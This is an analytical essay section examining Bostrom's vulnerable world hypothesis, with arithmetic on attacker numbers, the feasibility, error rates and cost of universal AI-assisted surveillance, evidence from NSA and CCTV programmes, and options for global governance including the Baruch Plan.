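Even a clear improvement in laboratory skill would be several stages away from an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes estimating the overall risk by combining the results of capability tests with historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Experts disagree a good deal about how seriously to take these threats, especially from people acting alone. A framework like this does not remove the disagreement, but people using it have to say whether they disagree about how many would try or about how many would succeed.

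### The case for a friendlier world

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more destructive. Many people in the technology industry believe that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever fewer people do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed around the most extreme situation may be poor rules for everything else.

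The demand for data is fair, because if the power of individuals had been growing steadily for decades, the worst attacks should have been getting worse, and it should be possible to plot them. But such data would be a better test of a steady trend than of Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery. For example, nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb of 1945 from figures up to 1944 for the most destructive single bomb.

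Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, is that even one such discovery is extremely unlikely. This is a stronger claim than Hanson's. Nielsen says he implicitly believed it for most of his life. He thought science was good on balance and that people should pursue it aggressively, restricting only obviously harmful applications such as leaded petrol. He now doubts that this principle should hold forever.

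He thinks the main question is whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning simple, cheap instructions for something immensely destructive that governments could hardly control. He expected people to say instinctively either yes or no, but he also found many who did not want to discuss it. In practice, these people accept the friendly view without having to defend it.

One of his calculations shows why he hesitates to assume that the laws of nature will keep humanity safe. Electricity with the same energy as a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost about $50,000. Nuclear weapons stay out of private hands because the right material is hard to obtain, not because the energy is too expensive, and nobody had reason to expect that difficulty before physicists understood the process.

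This is a good argument against confidence, but it does not make a recipe for ruin likely. Nielsen concedes that neither hypothesis is testable in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might ever invent. Someone could disprove the friendly view by finding a cheap way to end civilization. Without such a discovery, people tend to judge by their training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and biologists find such a recipe easier to believe in than economists do, because they have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results.

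A more modest version of the friendly view is easier to defend. Perhaps some recipes exist, but few people are both able and willing to follow them. Years of training, colleagues and a career give most scientists a lot to lose. That might provide a good deal of protection from a weapon that took five skilled people a year to make, but not from one that took an afternoon. Aum and the risk-chain model both concern the slower sort of case.

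### Would fewer potential attackers make the world safer?

If the danger is the product of motive and means, governments could try to change people's motives. Bostrom calls this preference modification and considers it unpromising against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He says that halving the apocalyptic residual might plausibly reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. This estimate follows from how little anyone knows about a future weapon.

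Suppose that devastating civilization would take some unknown number of attackers between 1 and 10^k, and that each order of magnitude is equally likely. With k = 3, for instance, the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If R people would attack, civilization falls whenever the number required is R or less. The probability of that is

log₁₀(R) / k

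Halving R reduces log₁₀(R) by 0.301, whatever R was. The probability therefore falls by 0.301/k, which is 10 percentage points for k = 3 and 5 for k = 6.

With k = 6 and Bostrom's figure of 8,000 attackers, the probability of devastation is 65%. Halving the number of attackers to 4,000 lowers it to 60%, a cut of nearly 8% of the original risk. Bostrom's percentages are about the right size, but they match the formula exactly only if the original risk was close to 100%.

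He justifies the assumption by imagining a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people. He suggests that the figure may be roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. Killing 15% of humanity would then take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers, respectively. Reducing the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent disaster in any of these five cases, while reducing it from 200 to 100 would prevent it only in the case where each attacker kills ten million.

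The conclusion changes if the assumption is wrong. If experts knew that it would take about 1,200 attackers to destroy civilization and that 2,000 people were willing, halving that number to 1,000 would save civilization. If 8,000 were willing, halving would achieve nothing, because the remaining 4,000 would still be enough. The small, dependable benefit of 5% or 10% is an average over such cases, and it exists only because nobody knows the real numbers.

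A bigger problem is that the calculation treats R as a fixed number of people who will all attack. If most years pass without an attacker, and a single success is enough to destroy the world, then halving the number of attackers nearly halves the risk. In Sotos's model, cutting a yearly risk of 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk over fifty years from 39% to 22%. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives is therefore justified if the residual numbers in the thousands and the weapon is easy to get, but not if there are only one or two capable attackers in a century.

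Bostrom thinks that only radically re-engineering human nature worldwide would shrink the residual enough to remove the threat. He is more hopeful about the first years after a dangerous discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory could use it. Employers could then screen a small group of applicants closely, and the time gained could be used to develop other defences.

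American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must already assess whether staff with access to them are suitable. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate these rules, so a determined person can look for a country with laxer ones. He adds that the checks focus on samples of microorganisms, although information and techniques are becoming the greater concern. He also allows that a small increase in general benevolence might help indirectly by making people more willing to support stronger institutions, even if it never reached those who would destroy the world. Harsh controls might instead create new attackers, which would be one of the costs of global control.

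The size of the residual also determines how effective the police would have to be. If 8,000 people would attack and one success is enough, a force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Sotos's 10,000 capable people, each with a one in 10 million chance of attacking in any year, would produce about one attack every thousand years. Police who stopped nine in ten of those attackers would raise the median survival time from 700 years to 7,000, and might do so without watching anyone outside the laboratories.

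## Universal surveillance to stop attacks before they happen

If only a few thousand specialists could make a catastrophic weapon, the police could watch them. A weapon that almost anyone could make from household materials would be much harder to guard against, because nobody could list the suspects in advance. In that case, Bostrom argues, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack.

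### The High-tech Panopticon

The original panopticon was a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, in which a guard could watch any inmate and no inmate could tell when. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" applies the idea to the whole population. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. It works as follows:

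1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
2. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit.
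5. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and staff monitor the officers.

The details are illustrative. Glasses could replace the necklace, and members of the public could do some of the monitoring. A group of 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. In a more limited version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags.

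Bostrom describes the Panopticon to illustrate very intensive surveillance, not to recommend it. He gave the tag its Orwellian name to remind readers of other ways a government could use it. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason to develop such capacities, but he doesn't say whether that reason outweighs the ones against. Critics who treat the Panopticon as his plan for the world are therefore mistaken. However, his claim that only ubiquitous surveillance would give civilization a general defence against such weapons is strong enough to need testing.

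### The argument and its first three premises

Bostrom's case for building the system in advance has five premises:

1. Someone discovers a Type-1 technology, which makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
2. Secrecy, control of materials and deterrence fail to keep people from using it.
3. The only remaining defence is to intercept attackers before they act.
4. Interception has to be nearly perfect, because a few successes, or even one, would devastate civilization.
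5. A system this reliable takes years to build, while the warning might last only days.

If all five are true, states that want protection must have the system in place before the discovery.

Nobody knows whether the first premise will come true. Bostrom says the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance roughly matches the probability of the vulnerable world hypothesis. This overstates the case for surveillance alone, because watching individuals helps mainly against Type-1 vulnerabilities. That case depends on how likely it is that someone will develop a weapon that is easy to make and whose preparation a camera could recognise.

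The second premise is well supported in the case of secrecy. If 1,000 scientists know a dangerous fact and each independently has a 1% chance of publishing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. American agencies tried to block strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s and failed. When some scientists tried to hold back research on bird flu, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record is biased, since a successful attempt to bury a discovery might never become public.

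Deterrence is also assumed to fail against the apocalyptic residual. Controlling materials, however, has worked well for nuclear weapons, which only nine states possess and no terrorist group is believed to have had. It fails only if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Much of the case for watching people instead of materials depends on whether biology will ever be like that, which is uncertain.

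The third premise seems to overlook vaccines, protective equipment and clean air, which could limit an attack after it began. Bostrom can reply that a Type-1 technology is by definition one that devastates civilization in the default condition, so ordinary defences must already have failed. But this reply makes the first premise harder to support, because it now requires that an amateur might one day make a virus that defeats every defence people could reasonably prepare. Later defences might still remove the vulnerability. States would then need the surveillance for only a limited period, though they might not be willing to give it up.

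In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) argue for less privacy on grounds that do not depend on a future invention. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mainly about those close to them and about the near future, while technology lets them harm strangers everywhere. They also think that doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. They conclude that liberal democracies should accept more surveillance to prevent terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and they deny that a moral right to privacy rules this out. They hope that moral enhancement, perhaps with drugs or genetics, will eventually improve people's motives.

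Their argument supports somewhat more surveillance than many liberals would accept, but it doesn't show that governments should watch everyone all the time. Someone who thinks there is no right to privacy can still doubt that a particular system would catch anybody. The officials who run it would have the same evolved psychology as the people they watch.

### How reliable would interception have to be?

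Suppose someone tries to end civilization once a year and a single success is enough. If the police stop each attempt with probability *p*, independently of the others, civilization survives a century with probability *p*^100. For a 99% chance of survival, *p* must be about 99.99%, so the police can miss only about one attempt in 10,000. The table shows how survival depends on reliability and the number of attempts.

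| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of surviving a century, one attempt a year | Chance of surviving a century, one attempt a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 35% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

A police force that stopped 99 out of 100 attacks would be remarkably good by ordinary standards, but in the first case civilization would still probably fall within the century. If attempts were ten times rarer, police could miss ten times as large a share of them without increasing the overall risk. Preventing people from becoming attackers, or making the weapon harder to build, therefore also makes the police's job easier.

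The police don't need to be nearly perfect if each attack is smaller. If 8,000 attackers could each kill a million people, the police would have to stop just over 85% of them to keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion. Hundreds of millions of people could still die, and the economic damage might well reach his other threshold, so no government would be satisfied. But the fourth premise, in its strict form, applies only to weapons that devastate civilization in one or a few uses.

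Even finding out whether a system was reliable enough would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it missed fewer than one attack in 10,000, testers would have to stage about 30,000 realistic mock attacks without a single miss. Real attackers would also learn from experience. They might damage the tag, work out which movements the software ignored, or hide one dangerous step among many ordinary ones. The mock attacks could include only the tricks that testers had thought of.

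### How many innocent people would it flag?

Bostrom asks whether watchers could distinguish preparations for an attack from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Because attackers are so rare, even a very accurate test could flag many more innocent people than attackers.

Suppose Bostrom's 8,000 potential attackers are all plotting. A test that catches 99% of them finds 7,920. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter caught. The next table shows the results for other false-alarm rates, with the detection rate still at 99%.

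| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocents per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom thinks that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He may be right about public opinion. But to achieve that ratio, the test could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, and the authorities would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. If plotters were a hundred times rarer, the same test would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter caught.

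These figures apply if the system assesses each person only once. If it assessed everyone daily, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 8 million false alarms a day, and the average person would set one off about every three years.

Eight million false alarms may be tolerable if each one means only that someone watches a recording. If each review took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all in a day. The Panopticon has several stages for this reason, and arrest is supposed to be the last.

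The stages reduce false alarms but increase misses. Suppose that, of the people the software flags in the one-off test, the officers clear 99% of the innocents and recognise 99% of the plotters. About 80,000 innocents and 7,840 plotters remain, so the ratio of innocents to plotters falls from 1,000 to about ten. But the system now catches only 98% of plotters and misses about 160. If one of the 160 could end civilization, the system would be far too weak for the fourth premise.

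Unless it has better information, a surveillance system can catch more plotters only by flagging more innocent people. Cameras could provide that information for some weapons, such as bombs, which few people have an innocent reason to assemble. Biological weapons are harder to detect, because a tube of lethal virus looks the same as a tube of harmless virus, and a researcher might have good reasons to handle both.

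### Could the world afford it?

Bostrom says that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP. He doesn't claim that the cost was already this low in 2019. The percentage depends on whether economists convert each country's output to dollars at market exchange rates (nominal GDP) or adjust for lower prices in poorer countries (purchasing-power GDP). The world figures below are approximate.

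| Year | Cost at $140 a person | Share of nominal world GDP | Share of purchasing-power world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.1 trillion | 1.2% of $87 trillion | 0.8% of $135 trillion |
| 2026 | $1.1 trillion | Just under 1% of $120 trillion | 0.5% of $210 trillion |

When Bostrom published the claim, it was true only if GDP was measured by purchasing power. It is now narrowly true by both measures, though adjusting the $140 for American inflation since 2019 would put it back above 1% of nominal GDP. Neither measure is clearly the right one. Governments would pay the freedom officers local wages, which favours using purchasing power, but they would buy many of the cameras and chips at world prices, which favours using nominal GDP.

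The average cost of $140 a person would equal 14% of the economy in a country with an income of $1,000 a person, so richer countries would have to pay for the system there or leave a gap in its coverage.

Bostrom suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would save money on courts, prisons and ordinary police. This is possible, but it should not count as a saving until someone has shown that the system works as claimed.

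Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimates that having AI watch all 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for text and images) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Patel adds that a given level of AI ability has been getting ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the annual cost would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

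Under the same assumptions, a Panopticon with one camera per person, sampled every ten seconds, would cost roughly $315 per person a year, more than twice Bostrom's figure. It could still miss much of what someone's hands do between samples. Sampling every second would cost about $3,150, though that would fall to about $32 in two years if prices really dropped tenfold each year.

The tags, networks, storage and staff would cost extra, and their prices are not falling tenfold a year. Even so, based on these numbers, the project may soon be affordable, though its effectiveness is much less certain.

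### What existing programmes have achieved

The closest large test is the American government's attempt to find terrorists using the whole country's telephone records. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting the records in bulk after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Once one of 22 designated officials found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had 100 contacts, three steps could reach a million numbers.

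The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in 2013. The board's five members received classified briefings from agencies including the NSA, FBI and CIA, watched a demonstration of the system, and sent the agencies their draft account of the programme's effectiveness for correction. The board's chairman presented the results to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

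The board concluded that the programme had shown "only minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and it knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records mostly gave investigators more leads on people they already knew about, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the five members disagreed with some of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations.

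*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, from the Washington think tank New America, examined the cases of 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology whom the United States had charged with terrorism since 2001, to find what had started each investigation. Bulk phone records played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people. Surveillance of foreigners abroad under a separate law, Section 702, played a role in 4.4%, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in another 1.3%. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence started most of the investigations. For 28% of the cases, the public record did not show how the investigation began.

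Officials claimed the NSA programmes helped to prevent more than 50 attacks. According to New America, the government used only one plot to justify collecting phone records, in which a San Diego taxi driver sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group. The government said the database made investigations faster, but after the NSA linked the driver's number to Somalia, the FBI waited two months before it began an investigation and tapped his phone.

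Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, calls the study "fatally flawed". The NSA mainly watches foreigners overseas, so a list of American citizens and residents is a poor place to look for its successes. An operation that disrupts a plot abroad may never lead to an American trial. Information can also help during an investigation, for example by showing whether accomplices are still at large after a bombing. Of the 105 separate incidents in the database, 24 happened before 2006, when the phone programme took its later legal form.

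These are good objections to using the study to judge the NSA. They weaken the finding about phone records much less, because the board had access to classified material, considered successes that never reached a court, and came to a similar conclusion. In a separate report later in 2014, the board judged the Section 702 programme, which has to select foreign targets, to be valuable. Selecting targets may work better than collecting everyone's records, but the two programmes also gathered different kinds of information, which could explain the difference.

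The phone programme is also only a partial test of the Panopticon, because call records contain far less than continuous video and sound, and a plotter who works alone may call nobody. But New America found that the authorities had often failed to understand or share what they already knew, a problem that more collection would not solve. For example, two of the 2001 hijackers were known to be in the United States before the attacks.

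Cameras have a better record, but against more common crimes. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza et al.) statistically combined the results of 40 years of evaluations. Crime fell by about 13% on average in places with cameras compared with similar places without them, a modest but statistically significant effect. The effect was largest in car parks, and larger where staff actively watched the screens or where cameras were one of several measures. The review found no significant effect on violent crime.

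A 13% reduction in crime is worthwhile for a city, but the same reduction in attacks would be nearly useless against a weapon that needs to work only once. Cameras in car parks may also work mostly by deterring thieves who don't want to be caught, which wouldn't deter people who are willing to die in an attack. However, the cameras in these studies covered only selected places and usually relied on tired people to monitor them, so universal AI monitoring could achieve more.

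### What AI has changed

Until recently, governments could collect much more than they could read. American banks, for example, must report suspicious-looking transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, McKenzie says that the unit receives about 4 million of these reports a year and reads almost none of them. Immigration officers run about a million searches a year on the same database. The reports have come to serve less as warnings than as records that another agency searches for people it already has in mind.

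AI could read all of the reports. If each were 5,000 tokens long, reading 4 million would cost about $2,000 at the price Patel assumes. Software could then compare every report with every other, which no staff of investigators could do. Someone would still have to investigate the promising leads, and faster reading would not reduce the share of reports that are false alarms, which may be most of them.

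Patel argues that mass surveillance of this kind is already legal in the United States, because the constitutional protection against searches does not cover data that people have given to banks, phone companies and internet providers. That is broadly right, though in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Patel thinks a shortage of people to monitor the data has limited this surveillance in practice, and that once AI removes that limit, only a political norm will restrain it.

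AI companies have some influence over that norm. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post by someone at OpenAI, defends the company's agreement with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The post says both sides explicitly understand that OpenAI's models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including by analyzing data that anyone can buy. It concedes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden, which is a reason not to rely on a contract alone.

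By 2026, AI has greatly weakened the objection that nobody could watch so much material, but it has done much less to show that watching would stop rare attacks. The board's review of the phone records had access to secret cases and counted the plots prevented, and no public evaluation of AI monitoring appears to match it. Better software may well reduce both misses and false alarms, but real plots are so rare that developers have few examples to train it on.

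### Does the system have to exist beforehand?

Bostrom supports the fifth premise with a scenario. A leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger in search of readers explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only days or hours to act. A surveillance system for the whole population would take many years to build, even after it won political support, so starting then would be too late.

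The conclusion follows if events move this fast, but they may not. Bostrom allows that only specialists might be able to use a new weapon for the first few years, which would leave time for narrower measures. The assumption of speed is therefore much stronger for a simple recipe than for a technique that takes practice.

A very short warning also creates a problem for the Panopticon, because its software would have to recognise preparations that nobody had known about a week earlier. Officials would have to understand the new method and describe it to the software in enough detail to catch attackers without flagging people who were just cooking or studying chemistry. They would also have to avoid spreading the method further. A system that monitored every screen could identify who had read the blog post, but if millions had read it, most of them would only be curious.

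One compromise would be to build the system early and leave it on standby until an emergency. Bostrom thinks this might be feasible but accepts that it would have some of the drawbacks of active surveillance, including a higher risk of oppression. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the government may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could misuse them.

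Keeping the system on standby also makes it harder to reach the reliability that the fourth premise requires. Operators who seldom used it would have little practice and would not know its real error rates. They would learn more by running it all the time, but that would mean giving up standby.

Bostrom's reply to those who would rather wait is that a careful system built in a calm period might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis. This is plausible, since governments do adopt drastic measures after attacks. The NSA, for example, began its bulk collection within months of September 2001. But a state in crisis could take over the careful system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one. Whether building early reduces the danger therefore depends on how well the safeguards would survive the crisis.

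Public support would also be hard to win in time. Bostrom expects strong support for the Panopticon after a few cities have been destroyed, but he admits that without such clear evidence the will to act may never appear. His argument implies that the best time to build it is when the public is least likely to agree. He also describes a gradual route, in which people accept more monitoring because each step is convenient, until a small change completes the system. This would avoid waiting for a disaster, but people would never have agreed to the system as a whole.

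### Insiders and exempt laboratories

Even if the system could monitor every ordinary citizen, it would still depend on the people who ran it being trustworthy. Suppose it employed one officer for every 1,000 people, or 8 million in all. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, about eight of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. Careful screening would reduce that number, but the job would also attract people who wanted to learn what the software missed or to suppress an alarm.

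The panel of 100 random citizens offers some protection. To suppress a recording, an attacker would have to keep at least 91 of them from voting for an investigation, and doing this by bribery would be very hard. It would be much easier if the citizens did not understand what they were watching, and most people would not understand a recording of someone working with viruses. A panel of biologists would understand more, but it would be smaller and easier to corrupt.

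Government laboratories are a larger gap. Governments would want to exempt military and biodefence work from ordinary monitoring, because recordings of secret research are a security risk. Even the ban on nuclear physics that Bostrom imagines in "easy nukes" exempts high-security government facilities. Yet people in such laboratories already have the materials and training for an attack. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors had charged him.

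Sometimes the state itself is the offender. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued to develop them. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. A Soviet system that watched every citizen of Sverdlovsk might not have prevented this, because the people running it would have answered to the same government as the people making the anthrax.

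A country's leaders can also lose control of its nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

A state might also refuse to monitor its citizens at all. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused out of respect for privacy and was otherwise well governed. Other countries would have grounds for complaint, but they might have no safe way to force it to monitor its citizens if it was a nuclear power or insisted that they had no say over its laboratories.

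## World government and other forms of global control

Surveillance inside a country cannot restrain the government that runs it, so Bostrom pairs preventive policing with strong global governance. He leaves the form of that governance open. The options range from a treaty with inspectors to a world empire, and they differ greatly in how much they concentrate power.

### Why something would have to bind states

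Invented numbers can illustrate the "safe first strike" scenario. Each of two rival governments values continued peace at 100, starting a war and surviving it at 60, and being attacked first at 0. A government that waits gets 100 if its rival also waits and 0 if the rival attacks, so striking looks better once the government thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If a new weapon made striking first safer, and so worth 90, the threshold would fall to 10%. Both governments would still prefer peace, but each would have to worry that the other might strike first out of fear.

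An authority that reliably punished aggressors would change those numbers, but watching every citizen of both countries would not. If punishment reduced the value of striking first to 10, a government would attack only if it thought its rival was more than 90% likely to attack.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, each country is tempted to let others pay for emissions cuts. For example, 50 identical countries might each be able to cut their emissions at a cost of $100 billion, with each cut worth $20 billion to every country. If all 50 act, each gains $900 billion after costs. A country that refuses while the others go ahead gains $980 billion, so every government has a reason to refuse, even if it has perfect control over its own factories.

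Bostrom says effective global governance would make the first-strike problem "trivial", because a global authority would forbid states to use the weapon. It might keep some nuclear weapons to deter anyone who tried to rebuild an arsenal. But this assumes that the authority already exists. Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence that states would not solve the problem without one. Decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though everyone accepted that a nuclear war could start by accident, and getting rid of most of the weapons might also have saved more than $10 trillion.

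States have managed some global dangers without a world government. None has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and governments phased out CFCs through a treaty. But industry had found substitutes for CFCs, and nuclear deterrence works only while governments believe that the other side could strike back. Neither case is much of a guide to how states would handle a weapon that gives the advantage to whoever uses it first.

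Type-1 dangers may need control at both levels, since one country with poor policing could endanger all the others. Someone would have to be able to compel any country that failed to keep an adequate system running. If each of the United Nations' 193 members independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them did would be only 14%. At 99.9% each, it would be 82%.

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up global control after a danger appeared. Negotiations can last for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Officials might also be unable to explain publicly why they needed an agreement, because the explanation would spread the dangerous method.

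### Five forms of global control

Under a treaty with inspections, states promise to limit what they do and let outsiders check, but they remain sovereign and can often withdraw. A hegemonic state is a country strong enough to impose its will on all the others. A federal world state divides power between a central authority and its members, while in a unitary world state local governments have only the powers the centre allows them.

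A singleton is a different kind of category because it depends on power rather than constitution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

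| Form | Who has the last word | Would it satisfy Bostrom's 2019 argument? | Is it a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | Each state | Only if inspectors find violations in time and other states can stop them | Normally not |
| Hegemonic state | The strongest country, when it chooses to act | In theory, if it can impose safeguards on every other country | Only if it can also keep rivals from catching up |
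| Federal world state | The centre, in the fields assigned to it | Yes, if those fields include the dangerous technologies and the centre can enforce its decisions on the largest members | Only if it can prevent a successful secession and has broad enough powers |
| Unitary world state | The centre, in every field | Yes, if it really controls its territory | Usually |
| Singleton | Whoever or whatever is supreme | Yes, if it uses its power for this purpose | By definition |

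A world government too weak to put down a rebellion would not be a singleton, and neither would a strong one if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton need not look like a government. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost undetectable, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A worldwide liberal democracy could also be a singleton, even if its citizens disagreed about nearly everything.

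*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) shows how loose a world state could be. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. A world state would therefore need the final say over war, but countries could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even armies, as long as someone could command a collective response to threats. It would not need a president. Wendt thinks the European Union already comes close to meeting these requirements within its own region.

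Bostrom's 2019 argument requires less than a singleton. The global authority would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it would not have to settle trade disputes or collect taxes for schools. It would not have to act legitimately either. Bostrom writes that one superpower could in theory satisfy the needs of the vulnerable world hypothesis if it became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency.

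He is describing the minimum that his hypothesis requires, not recommending American or Chinese supremacy. Even that minimum may not be enough. A dominant country could inspect everyone else's laboratories, but nobody could inspect its own without its permission, so an accident or a malicious insider there might still cause the catastrophe.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The most ambitious official attempt to put a weapon under world control began soon after Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of America's wartime science, thought the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, and argued that only international agreements could protect anyone from the bigger bombs that would follow. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, their ideas appeared in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which was mostly Oppenheimer's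 work and evolved into the official American proposal. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would have had far more power than an ordinary inspectorate:

- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
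- It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, including all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities.
- It would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors and the production of radioactive tracers.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat.

Giving the Authority sole control of dangerous work would have made inspection much easier. If a country can lawfully run an enrichment plant, inspectors have to work out what it intends to do with the uranium. Under Baruch's plan, they would only have had to find the plant, because only the Authority could lawfully operate one. The universal surveillance discussed earlier lacks this advantage, since most of what its software would flag is legal.

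The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so a government could have seized a plant on its territory. Baruch estimated that it might then produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted serious, immediate and certain penalties for seizing a plant, illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, obstructing the Authority, or running a dangerous project without a licence.

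Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such penalties. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its veto to protect itself after breaking this agreement, though he did not seek to change the veto in other matters. The plan would have taken effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after an adequate system of control was working.

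Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that reversed the steps, with a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. The historian David Holloway traces the Soviet response through documents from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. But a scientific adviser warned him that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. The inspection would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

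At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

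Each side had understandable reasons to want the other to go first. American conventional forces were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so the United States would not give up its bombs without reliable controls. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to outsiders while its main rival still had the world's only atomic weapons. The vote also suggests why the veto mattered so much to the Soviet Union, since without it a majority of ten to two could have authorised punishing the country.

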